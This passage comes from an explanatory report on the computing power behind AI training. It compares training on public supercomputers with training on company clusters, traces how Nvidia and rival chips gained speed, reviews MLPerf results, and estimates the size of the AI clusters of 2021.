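- **HPL:** 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP / 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s = 710,000 seconds, or 8.2 days
- **HPL-MxP:** 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP / 2.004 × 10^18 FLOP/s = 157,000 seconds, or 44 hours
- **HPCG:** 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP / 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 19.6 million seconds, or 227 days

Real training would take longer than 44 hours and almost certainly longer than 8.2 days. One reason is that Fugaku's processors support the standard 16-bit number format but not bfloat16, whose wider range makes training more stable. *RedPajama* (2024) reports the same difficulty on Summit, whose older Nvidia V100 chips also lack bfloat16. The researchers used the standard format with loss scaling, which multiplies the model's error by a large factor so that small adjustments do not round to zero. They also had to lower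 the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, and suspected that this slowed the model's progress. Training in 32 bits would be safer, but it would halve Fugaku's peak to 1.07 exaflop/s.

Another reason is that the work is difficult to divide. HPL-MxP spreads one large calculation over the machine, and operators choose its size to suit the machine. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in steps of up to 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 texts of 2,048 tokens each. If all of Fugaku's processors shared one step, each text would be split among about 100 of them. Each processor would multiply only a small piece of every table and would have to exchange results with the others layer by layer. At the HPL-MxP speed, the step would last 1.7 seconds. The processors would then have to combine their adjustments to all 175 billion parameters before starting the next step.

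*Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a cosmology model that Tabuchi and colleagues trained on 16,384 A64FX processors, the type used in Fugaku, at about 2% of their 32-bit peak. At that rate, training GPT-3 on all of Fugaku would take about 170 days. However, the cosmology model had only 7 million parameters, and small models leave processors idle more often, so that rate is pessimistic for language models.

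### Models trained on supercomputers

Few teams have used a large share of a public supercomputer to train one model. The table compares five cases, one of them on a machine that the TOP500 does not list. Several were speed tests over a few steps, which don't capture the time that full training runs lose to failures and restarts.

| Model | Machine | Chips used | Parameters | Training tokens | Utilisation at 16 bits |
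|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku | 13,824 A64FX | 13 billion | 380 billion | not stated |
| BaGuaLu | New Sunway machine | 96,000 SW26010-Pro | 14.5 trillion, mixture of experts | speed test | about 20% |
| Test by Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 3,072 halves of MI250X chips | 1 trillion | speed test | 32% |
| Apertus 70B | Alps | up to 4,096 GH200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 32% |
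| Satellite-image model | LineShine | 40,960 LX2 | 6.3 billion | speed test | 15.7% |

In 2024, Tokyo Tech announced Fugaku-LLM, a language model that Japanese universities and companies trained from scratch on data that was about 60% Japanese text. By the formula in the first section, its training took 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-3's. The team adapted software written for GPUs, but the existing routines for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) ran slowly on Fugaku's processors. Rewriting these routines made the multiplication six times as fast, and work on the network tripled the speed of communication. Tokyo Tech reported these gains but not what share of peak speed the training reached. On 13,824 processors, the run would have taken six months at 2% of the 32-bit peak, or 18 days at 20%.

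Training a model takes memory for each parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. Dash and colleagues, in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2024), tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and a trillion parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, the largest needs 14 terabytes. Each half of an MI250X chip in Frontier works as a separate processor with 64 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of that model needs at least 219 of these processors.

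Spreading the layers over so many processors creates idle time, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. Developers reduce the idle time by cutting each training step into many small pieces, so that different layers can process different pieces at once. With 64 groups of layers, each group is idle for half the time if the step is cut into 64 pieces, but only 4% of the time if it is cut into 1,600. This method favours large steps, and the trillion-parameter test used 19.7 million tokens per step. Utilisation fell from 38% for the smallest model to 32% for the largest.

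BaGuaLu was a training test on the Chinese supercomputer that succeeded Sunway TaihuLight. Researchers also simulated a quantum circuit on this newer machine in 2021. Ma and colleagues, in *BaGuaLu* (2022), reported more than one exaflop/s in mixed precision on over 37 million cores, compared with a combined 16-bit peak of about 5.3 exaflop/s for the chips. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few groups of parameters for processing. These groups may be on distant chips, which makes network traffic heavy, so the team limited it by matching the division of the model to the layout of the network. The model had 14.5 trillion parameters, but each token used only a small fraction of them, so the parameter count overstates the size of the test. The test showed that the machine could hold and run such a model, but the team did not train it to a useful standard.

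Apertus is the strongest case in the table, because its developers finished and released the model. The Swiss AI Initiative (2025) reported in *Apertus* that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours. That works out to 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, or about 32% of its 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range for language models. On 4,096 chips, 6 million GPU-hours is 61 days of uninterrupted work, and the team estimated about 90 days with interruptions. Alps contains the same kind of Nvidia chips as company clusters, so the developers could use software that others had already tuned.

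A machine's age and type of chip therefore matter more for training than its rank does. Alps and Fugaku have almost the same HPL score, but training Apertus on Alps took over 200 times as much computation as training Fugaku-LLM on Fugaku.

Some published utilisation figures for Frontier need correcting because sources count its half-chips differently. Zhang and colleagues list 2,048 GPUs for the trillion-parameter test, but the 188 petaflop/s they give matches a utilisation of 32% only with 3,072 half-chips, the number in Dash and colleagues' paper. They also list a climate model, ORBIT-2, that reached 4.1 exaflop/s on 65,536 GPUs, at about 16% utilisation. Frontier has fewer than 40,000 whole chips, so these GPUs must be half-chips, and the correct utilisation is about 33%. The ORBIT-2 result is good evidence that training can run efficiently on most of a public supercomputer at once.

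### LineShine's processors

Accelerators provide over 99% of El Capitan's speed, according to course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026). LineShine has no accelerators, because its designers put matrix circuits inside the general-purpose processor instead. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* presents this as a way to avoid moving data between processors and GPUs.

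Each of the 304 cores in the LX2 processor has a vector unit and a matrix unit. The vector unit multiplies two rows of numbers pair by pair, so two rows of eight give eight products. The matrix unit multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other, which gives 64 products from the same 16 inputs, and adds them to an 8 × 8 table kept inside the core. These 64 multiplications and 64 additions make 128 FLOP per clock cycle. Multiplying by 304 cores and 1.55 billion cycles per second gives the processor's peak of 60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 64 bits. The matrix unit's peak is about four times the vector unit's, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026), so without the matrix unit, an LX2 core would do about as much per cycle as one of Fugaku's.

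Each LineShine processor has a 16-bit peak of 240 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a quarter of an H100's. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) reports that the processor uses 690 watts, and an H100 uses up to 700. LineShine nearly matches El Capitan in 64-bit operations per watt, but its processors do only about a quarter as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100. Training on LineShine would therefore use far more electricity than its HPL results suggest.

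Zhang and colleagues trained a model on LineShine that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed data. They measured how each improvement to the software shortened a training step of the 6.3-billion-parameter version on a single node, which has two processors:

| Stage | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Existing matrix library | 51.3 |
| Better use of memory | 26.3 |
| New matrix routines | 7.7 |
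| Faster communication | 6.1 |
| Less waiting for the training software | 5.0 |

The memory problem arises because each processor has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, backed by 256 gigabytes of slower memory. The team reserved the fast memory for the data that gained most from it. A group of cores can read its own fast memory at 450 gigabytes per second, but it can read fast memory attached to the node's other processor at only 45. The new matrix routines, which brought the largest gain, arrange the numbers so that the matrix units can reuse them before fetching more. In the last stage, the team gave the software's administrative work its own thread, which cut the overhead from 24% of the running time to 2%.

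Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* lists the absence of transfers between processors and GPUs as one advantage of such machines. This advantage looks modest given the measurements. Programmers still have to decide where to put data and when to move them, as they do with accelerators.

Training on 40,960 processors ran at 1.54 exaflop/s, including communication time. The team calculated this from the last ten of twenty steps. Each node ran at 76% of its speed alone, but only because the team increased the amount of data with the number of nodes, to 252 million tokens per step. GPT-3's largest steps used about one-eightieth as many.

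Zhang and colleagues found that the full machine reduced the model's error to a given level in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached that level after more than 5,000. The full machine saved time, but it processed 5,120 times as much data in each step, so its 50 steps used about 51 times as much data as 5,000 steps on four nodes. A developer with limited data would waste much of the machine's computation by using it this way.

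LineShine is nevertheless a usable training machine that China built without American GPUs. A second Chinese machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, has 45,056 accelerators in 5,632 nodes but is not on the TOP500. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes how researchers used both machines to train models that predict the forces between atoms.

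### How much capacity public machines could provide

There is a reasonable case for treating public supercomputers as a reserve of training capacity. *Ride the Wave*, an essay on the future of scientific computing, observes that national strategies increasingly combine AI clouds and scientific supercomputers into one strategic resource. The hardware is capable of training large models. ORBIT-2 ran on Frontier at 36% of the machine's HPL-MxP score, and at that speed the computation used to train GPT-3 would take 21 hours. If El Capitan reached the same share of its own score, it would perform 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly five times the amount above which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

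But the reserve is small compared with the largest training runs. El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier and LineShine have a combined HPL-MxP score of 47.6 exaflop/s. At that speed, they would need four months to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. At Frontier's 36%, they would need 11 months. They are also in different places, belong to two rival governments and use four types of chip, so nobody could combine them for one run.

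Company clusters are much larger. Tom's Hardware cites a peak of 498 exaflop/s for xAI's Colossus and estimates that it could train at about 75 exaflop/s with a utilisation like LineShine's. The peak looks too high for 16-bit work, since 200,000 H100s would provide only 198 exaflop/s. Even with the lower peak, Colossus would train about 20 times as fast as LineShine. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

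Limited access reduces the public share further. Supercomputing centres divide their machines among hundreds of research projects, and many limit a single job to a day or so, so teams must repeatedly save a long training run and queue again to continue it. El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. On machines with unusual chips, a team may also spend months on software routines that Nvidia's customers receive ready-made. *Ride the Wave* describes scientific computing as a niche that depends on hardware and software designed for larger markets. Newer public machines with Nvidia chips avoid much of the software problem, as Apertus demonstrated, but teams still have to share them with other users.

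The newest section of France's Jean Zay supercomputer has 1,456 H100s, which provide up to 12.75 million GPU-hours a year. Developers of the language model Lucie 7B used 574,564 of those hours over about three months, or roughly 5% of the annual supply, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). If the whole section were used to train one model for a year at 30% utilisation, it would perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 43 times GPT-3's training compute and less than 3% of Grok 4's.

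## The AI chips of 2021 and how chips have become faster

In 2021 Nvidia's A100 was replacing its V100 as the main chip in large AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that V100s made up more than 90% of the installed performance in their data between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 had passed 50% by July 2024.

The table compares these chips with later ones, using the manufacturers' specifications. The last column shows peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, which is the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

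| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit peak (petaflop/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Power (watts) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 21 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 300 | 139 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 gigabytes | 2020 | 54 | 0.312 | 2.0 | 400 | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 | 0.989 | 3.35 | 700 | 295 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 208 | 2.25 | 8 | 1,000 | 281 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 208 | 2.25 | 8 | 1,100 | 281 |
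| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 185 | 2.52 | 8 | 1,400 | 315 |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Nvidia still used to set its training records in June 2026. Nvidia also sells these chips together with its own general-purpose processors in the GB200 and GB300 systems, where each chip runs slightly faster, at about 2.5 petaflop/s.

### Where the speed came from

Nvidia builds its chips from many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor. The V100 has 80 of them. Each performs 1,024 FLOP per clock cycle at 16 bits, and the clock runs at 1.53 billion cycles per second:

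80 × 1,024 × 1.53 × 10^9 = 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s

The same calculation for later chips shows which factor grew.

| Change | Number of multiprocessors | FLOP per cycle in each | Clock rate | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 0.92 | × 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | × 1.22 | × 2 | × 1.30 | × 3.2 |
| H100 to B200 | × 1.12 | × 2 | × 1.01 | × 2.3 |

Over the whole period, the peak rose 18-fold, and wider matrix units account for a factor of eight. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of these units, which Nvidia introduced with the V100. Each unit multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of 16-bit numbers and adds a third table, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle on 32-bit numbers. Because one instruction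 to a matrix unit controls 128 operations, and each number in the two multiplied tables is used in four multiplications, the chip uses less area and energy to issue instructions and move data.

The first matrix units brought a one-time gain, making the V100 four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as it would be with its ordinary cores alone, and almost six times as fast as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016.

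Wider matrix units need more transistors. The B200 has ten times as many transistors as the V100 and performs 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per transistor. Most of the increase in transistors came from better manufacturing, which fits five times as many into the same area, while the total area of silicon only doubled.

The area doubled because the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies. The equipment that prints circuits can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the V100, A100 and H100 each took up more than 800. Nvidia therefore put two large dies in one package, with a fast link that lets them work as one chip. It had also combined dies in the K80 of 2014, but with a much slower connection. Large dies also contain more manufacturing defects. The full H100 design has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells the chip with at most 16,896 of them switched on,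 so it can still sell chips with a few faulty cores.

Chips have also become faster by using more power. The B200 uses 3.3 times as much as the V100. At the B200's efficiency, a chip limited to 300 watts would reach about 0.68 petaflop/s, less than an H100.

The gains in the table are all for 16-bit numbers, and lower precision adds to them. A multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so shorter numbers need much smaller circuits. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, as it does when the B300 reaches 4.5 petaflop/s at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the chip reaches 14 petaflop/s. Nvidia has cut back its 64-bit circuits so far that AMD's MI355X is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64 bits.

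### The processors announced in 2021

The companies that announced AI processors in 2021 tried several of these ways to make chips faster. In April, the American start-up Cerebras announced the WSE-2, a chip measuring 21.5 centimetres on each side. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras kept almost the whole wafer as one. It advertised 2.6 trillion transistors, 48 times as many as in an A100, and 850,000 cores.

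The WSE-2 stores data in 40 gigabytes of memory spread among its cores, with a total bandwidth of 20 petabytes per second, about 10,000 times the A100's. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that external memory bandwidth says very little about the performance of designs like this. But models larger than 40 gigabytes need storage outside the chip, and GPT-3's parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes. Cerebras used the WSE-2 to train its own language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but developers of the largest models did not adopt it.

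In May, Google announced the TPU v4, which it said was more than twice as fast as its predecessor. The chip's 16-bit peak was 0.275 petaflop/s, slightly below the A100's, but Google connected 4,096 of the chips in a single system with a peak of 1.1 exaflop/s. It used 6,144 TPU v4s to train PaLM, a 2022 language model that took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's later TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as two million H100s.

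Tesla's D1, announced in August 2021, had a higher claimed 16-bit peak than the TPU v4, at 0.362 petaflop/s, and used 400 watts. Tesla planned to combine 3,000 of the chips in a machine called Dojo to train software for self-driving cars. The D1 never became important outside Tesla, which also kept buying Nvidia's chips. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, but Elon Musk said in early 2026 that work on a successor would resume.

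AMD's MI250X, announced in November, used two dies three years before Nvidia's B200 did. AMD advertised up to 4.9 times the speed of competing accelerators in 64-bit scientific computing, but the chip's 16-bit peak of 0.383 petaflop/s was only about 20% above the A100's. The MI250X became important in public supercomputers, above all Frontier. Pilz and colleagues found that it and the TPU v4 had minority shares of AI cluster performance while the A100 was becoming dominant, although they probably undercount TPUs because Google used them internally and seldom discussed them.

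Peak speed was a poor predictor of which of these chips would succeed. Google trained the most important model on the TPU v4, the slowest per chip. It had large internal demand for the chip, software its engineers had developed over three earlier generations, and a network designed for training. Nvidia had similar advantages in software, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider a major reason rivals with comparable hardware have not displaced it.

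### What "2 nanometre" means

IBM (2021) announced the first chip made with 2-nanometre technology on 6 May. It said the technology could fit up to 50 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. IBM projected 45% higher performance or 75% lower energy use than 7-nanometre chips, such as the A100. It based this projection on the industry's expected scaling roadmap, not on measurements of a finished processor. The chip demonstrated a way of making transistors and could not train a model.

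Mass production of 2-nanometre chips began four and a half years later. *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (Chang and Chao, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer started at a factory in Kaohsiung. Its 2-nanometre chips are 10% to 15% faster than its 3-nanometre chips at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. None of the accelerators in the table above uses the 2-nanometre process.

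The "2-nanometre" in these chips' name refers to a generation of manufacturing, and no part of them has to be that size. Until the 1990s, the name of a process roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Manufacturers later kept reducing the number with each generation, even when they improved transistors by changing their shape or materials. IBM (2026) acknowledged this change in meaning when it presented a 0.7-nanometre technology in June. On a 2-nanometre chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are more than 40 nanometres apart.

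The density figures confirm that the names are not lengths. If they were, going from 2 to 0.7 nanometres would fit (2 / 0.7)² = 8.2 times as many transistors on the same area, but IBM reports that the number nearly doubles. TSMC's change from 3 to 2 nanometres would multiply density by 2.25, but the company reports an increase of just over 15%.

### Growth in speed and in speed per dollar

Estimates of how quickly chips improve range from 28% to 69% a year. Pilz and colleagues cite general growth rates for AI chips of 28% a year at 32 bits and 38% at 16 bits, which mean doubling times of 2.8 and 2.2 years. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates 36% a year at 16 bits, based on Epoch AI's database of over 170 accelerators. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025 and found growth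 of 62% a year for all of them and 69% for the fastest of each year.

Much of the disagreement comes from matrix units. Epoch AI tracks their speed separately from that of ordinary cores, so its growth rate leaves out the speed gained by moving from ordinary cores to matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because both kinds of circuit share the limited space on a chip. Chip specifications show how much this gain matters. From the P100 in 2016 to the B300 in 2025, the 16-bit peak grew 106-fold, or 1.68-fold a year. From the A100 in 2020, when matrix units were already standard, to the B300, it grew 7.2-fold, or 1.48-fold a year. The second rate is the better basis for forecasting the speed of leading chips, because the gain from introducing matrix units will not recur.

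Speed per chip has grown faster within the leading clusters, by a factor of 1.6 a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to buyers mostly choosing the best chips available rather than average ones.

Nvidia has advertised much faster progress. In 2024 it claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 × 10^12 FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 × 10^12 on the B200. The B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros. Going from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four, and the zeros account for a factor of two. The remaining gain is a factor of about 130, or 1.84 per year. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the claimed rate cannot last because the precision cannot keep falling.

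Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed because the chips have also become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates speed per dollar from each quarter's purchases, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more. By this estimate, it rose 49% a year after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 66%. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

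That estimate of 49% a year partly reflects gains at lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits, which raises a chip's score if its 4-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed. By this measure, the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times the performance per dollar. At 16 bits, it is only about 130 times as fast, or 24 times as fast per dollar. The GB300 also scores a third higher per dollar than the GB200, although both have the same 16-bit peak speed. Developers who train at 16 bits have therefore gained less than the estimate suggests.

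Per dollar, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 times as high as an H100, and the GB300 scores 2.3 times as high. Much of the TPU's advantage comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. It counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs, but the price it uses for Nvidia chips includes Nvidia's profit margin.

### When memory holds a chip back

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years, while their speed at 32-bit calculations doubled every 2.3 years. Using data up to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth grew faster than that, by 23% a year across all Nvidia's data-centre chips and 30% a year for the fastest ones. Much of the growth came from high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor and connects them with thousands of wires. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016,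 the highest bandwidth of any Nvidia chip more than doubled.

The combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown much faster, 4.1-fold a year according to Epoch AI, mainly because companies are buying more chips. Buying more chips does not speed up an individual chip whose arithmetic circuits are waiting for data.

A simple example shows the effect on training. Suppose that an A100 takes 100 milliseconds for one step. It spends 60 multiplying tables of numbers, where arithmetic sets the pace, and 40 on tasks such as updating the parameters, where memory does. An H100 has 3.2 times the peak speed and 1.6 times the bandwidth, so the step takes

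60 / 3.2 + 40 / 1.6 = 44 milliseconds

The H100 trains 2.3 times as fast, although its peak speed is 3.2 times as high. If its memory were no faster than the A100's, the step would take 59 milliseconds, and the gain would fall to 1.7 times. With that slower memory, even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave 40 milliseconds of memory work, limiting the gain to 2.5 times. A program that spent all its time waiting for memory would gain nothing from a higher peak speed.

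At 16 bits, the number of operations a chip must do to stay busy for each byte it fetches doubled between the V100 and the H100, then fell slightly with Blackwell. At 4 bits, the B300 needs 1,750 operations per byte. Each number is a quarter as long as at 16 bits, but the chip still has to use each one about 1.6 times as often.

Programmers can reduce the waiting by combining several operations, so that intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going to memory and back. Nvidia reports that combining operations and removing delays caused by the general-purpose processors together sped up training by 93% for one small mixture-of-experts model and by just over 8% for a much larger one.

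### Training times in MLPerf

MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, offers a check on advertised speeds. Companies submit results voluntarily. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Training v1.1 AI Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the tests measure how long a complete system takes to train a model to a fixed standard of quality. Software, memory and the network all affect the time, and a company cannot win by using such low precision that the model fails to learn.

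The H100's results resemble the example above. Byrne reports in *Hopper Leads MLPerf Training Scores* that it was on average twice as fast as the A100 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, which trains a program to play the board game Go, it was only slightly faster. These were early results, and Nvidia later improved its software for the chip.

At other times, training sped up more than the chips did. An IEEE Spectrum article republished by BINUS University reports that training became 6.8 to 11 times faster between the first MLPerf results and those of June 2021. Denser transistors would explain little more than a doubling, and the A100's peak 16-bit speed was only 2.5 times the V100's. Better software and larger systems must have provided most of the rest. *We are Training Much Faster Now* (2022), a blog post quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that training times nearly halved again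 in the following year. A100s still dominated the results, so new chips can explain little of that improvement.

The shortest training times also depend on how many chips are used. VentureBeat's *Nvidia, Intel claim new LLM training speed records* reports a 2.8-fold increase in speed on the language-model test over five months in 2023. Nvidia had used three times as many H100s (10,752, up from 3,584), so performance per chip fell slightly.

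Something similar happened with Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2025, Nvidia listed a best time of 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips. By June 2026, the record was 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips. The faster run used 13% more chip time, 57,900 chip-minutes compared with 51,200. Larger groups of chips spend more time communicating and, as on LineShine, can need more data to reach the same quality.

No single test covers the whole period since 2021, because MLCommons replaces old models. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that a small version of Llama 3.1 replaced BERT, a much older language model. MLCommons (2026) then added DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. MLCommons also reported that companies met the accuracy requirement using several methods of 4-bit training.

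The tests cover only a small part of a full training run. Nvidia's record for DeepSeek-V3 is 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips. At the highest speed per chip that Nvidia has reported for this model, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, around 1/2,000 of what DeepSeek needed to train the original model.

That speed is 1.648 petaflop/s on a GB300, achieved mostly with 8-bit numbers, and is about a third of the chip's 8-bit peak. Three months earlier the same chip had reached 1.298 petaflop/s, so new software alone raised the speed by 27%. In 2021, the team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft achieved 0.163 petaflop/s per A100 on its trillion-parameter model, or 52% of the 16-bit peak. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the A100 figure includes some repeated calculations. It suggests that the speed a well-tuned training run gets from one chip rose tenfold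 in five years, or about 1.6-fold a year, while the peak at the precision used for most of the work rose 16-fold.

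## The growth of company AI clusters

Companies have used faster chips and put many more of them in each cluster. Developers trained the largest models of 2021 on between 2,000 and 4,500 accelerators. By late November 2026, the world's largest site had the computing capacity of almost 1.5 million H100s.

### The clusters of 2021

Selene, which Nvidia built for its own engineers, is the best documented of the company clusters because it was on the TOP500, in sixth place. TOP500 lists 555,520 cores for Selene but not its number of accelerators. It counts each of an A100's 108 multiprocessors as a core, and each of Selene's servers has eight A100s and two general-purpose processors with 64 cores each:

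555,520 / (8 × 108 + 2 × 64) = 560 servers, or 4,480 A100s

At 0.312 petaflop/s per chip, Selene had a 16-bit peak of 1.4 exaflop/s, 22 times its HPL score. The same calculation gives 2,112 A100s for Microsoft's Voyager-EUS2, which ranked tenth.

Microsoft's more important machine, a cluster with 10,000 GPUs built for OpenAI, was not on the TOP500 list. When Microsoft announced the cluster in May 2020, it said the machine would rank among the world's five fastest supercomputers, but it published a blog post instead of a TOP500 result. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 GPUs in part of a Microsoft cluster.

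Google linked its TPUs in groups called pods. A third-generation pod had 1,024 chips, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind joined four pods to train its language model Gopher. TPUs lack circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, so they are poorly suited to HPL, and Google did not enter its pods in the ranking.

Meta announced its Research SuperCluster in January 2022, with 6,080 A100s and plans for 16,000. It also chose a blog post over the TOP500.

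| Cluster | Owner | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | TOP500 rank, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | Nvidia | 4,480 A100 | 1.40 | 6 |
| Voyager-EUS2 | Microsoft | 2,112 A100 | 0.66 | 10 |
| Cluster for OpenAI | Microsoft | 10,000 V100 | 1.25 | not listed |
| Four TPU v3 pods | Google | 4,096 TPU v3 | 0.50 | not listed |
| Research SuperCluster (January 2022) | Meta | 6,080 A100 | 1.90 | not listed |

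Public machines still had higher peak speeds. Summit, second on the TOP500, had 27,648 V100s and a 16-bit peak of 3.5 exaflop/s, two and a half times Selene's. But scientists from many fields shared Summit, while the companies could train one model on thousands of chips for weeks.

### The large models of 2021

Developers used clusters of this size to train language models published in 2021, including Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, Gopher from DeepMind, and Yuan 1.0 from the Chinese server manufacturer Inspur. The training compute in the table comes from the formula in the first section.

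| Model | Accelerators | Duration | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 3,360 A100 | about 35 days (estimate) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 38 days | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 2,128 GPUs | 16 days | 245 billion | 180 billion | 2.6 × 10^23 |

The duration for Megatron-Turing NLG is an estimate based on speeds its developers published for up to 3,360 of Selene's chips. With 3,360 chips, a training step of 3.9 million tokens took 44.4 seconds, and training on 270 billion tokens requires about 69,000 steps. If the developers used all 4,480 chips, the run could have taken as little as 27 days.

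Inspur put the training compute of Yuan 1.0 at 4,095 petaflop/s-days, or 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That equals 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the standard formula's 6, so the company evidently counted the work of recalculating intermediate results. By the standard formula, Yuan 1.0 took less training compute than GPT-3, although it had 40% more parameters.

Selene could have supported a much larger run. With all of its chips working at 40% utilisation for 100 days, it would have delivered

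4,480 × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 15 times GPT-3's training compute and 5.6 times Megatron-Turing NLG's. A developer willing to occupy a whole cluster for months could therefore have trained considerably larger models on the hardware of 2021.

Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs, assuming 40% utilisation. Companies also need their chips for experiments and for running finished models, so the size of a cluster is a poor estimate of the size of its training runs.

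### How Pilz and colleagues counted clusters

No public list of AI clusters existed, so Pilz and colleagues compiled one. They looked for groups of AI chips on a single campus that had at least 1% of the leading machine's speed when they started operating. Automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" covered January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows and returned over 20,000 web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted cluster names and chip counts from these pages, producing about 2,500 possible clusters, which the researchers checked by hand.

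They added machines from the TOP500, MLPerf and reports on AI models, and two analysts searched Chinese sources. For many TOP500 machines, they worked out the number of chips from the number of cores, much as in the calculation for Selene above.

The full dataset had 825 entries, including 501 qualifying machines from 2019 to 2025. The researchers removed 113 planned machines, 99 that were too small or otherwise unsuitable, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have spanned several sites and 15 whose existence was doubtful, leaving 470 for their analysis. The growth rates come from a smaller group of 57 machines that started operating in 2019 or later and were among the world's ten fastest at the time.

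Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. They compared their chip counts with outside estimates of production and ownership. The dataset included 20% to 37% of all H100s and 43% of Meta's, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's H100s. It had a plausible match for about half of the 25 largest training runs.

The dataset covers too few clusters to measure the world's total computing power. Low coverage matters less for estimating how fast the largest clusters have grown, because companies are more likely to publicise these than smaller ones. Still, an unreported Google cluster could easily be among the ten largest. The growth estimate is too high if the dataset misses large clusters from the early years, and too low if it misses recent ones.

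### Growth from 2019 to 2025

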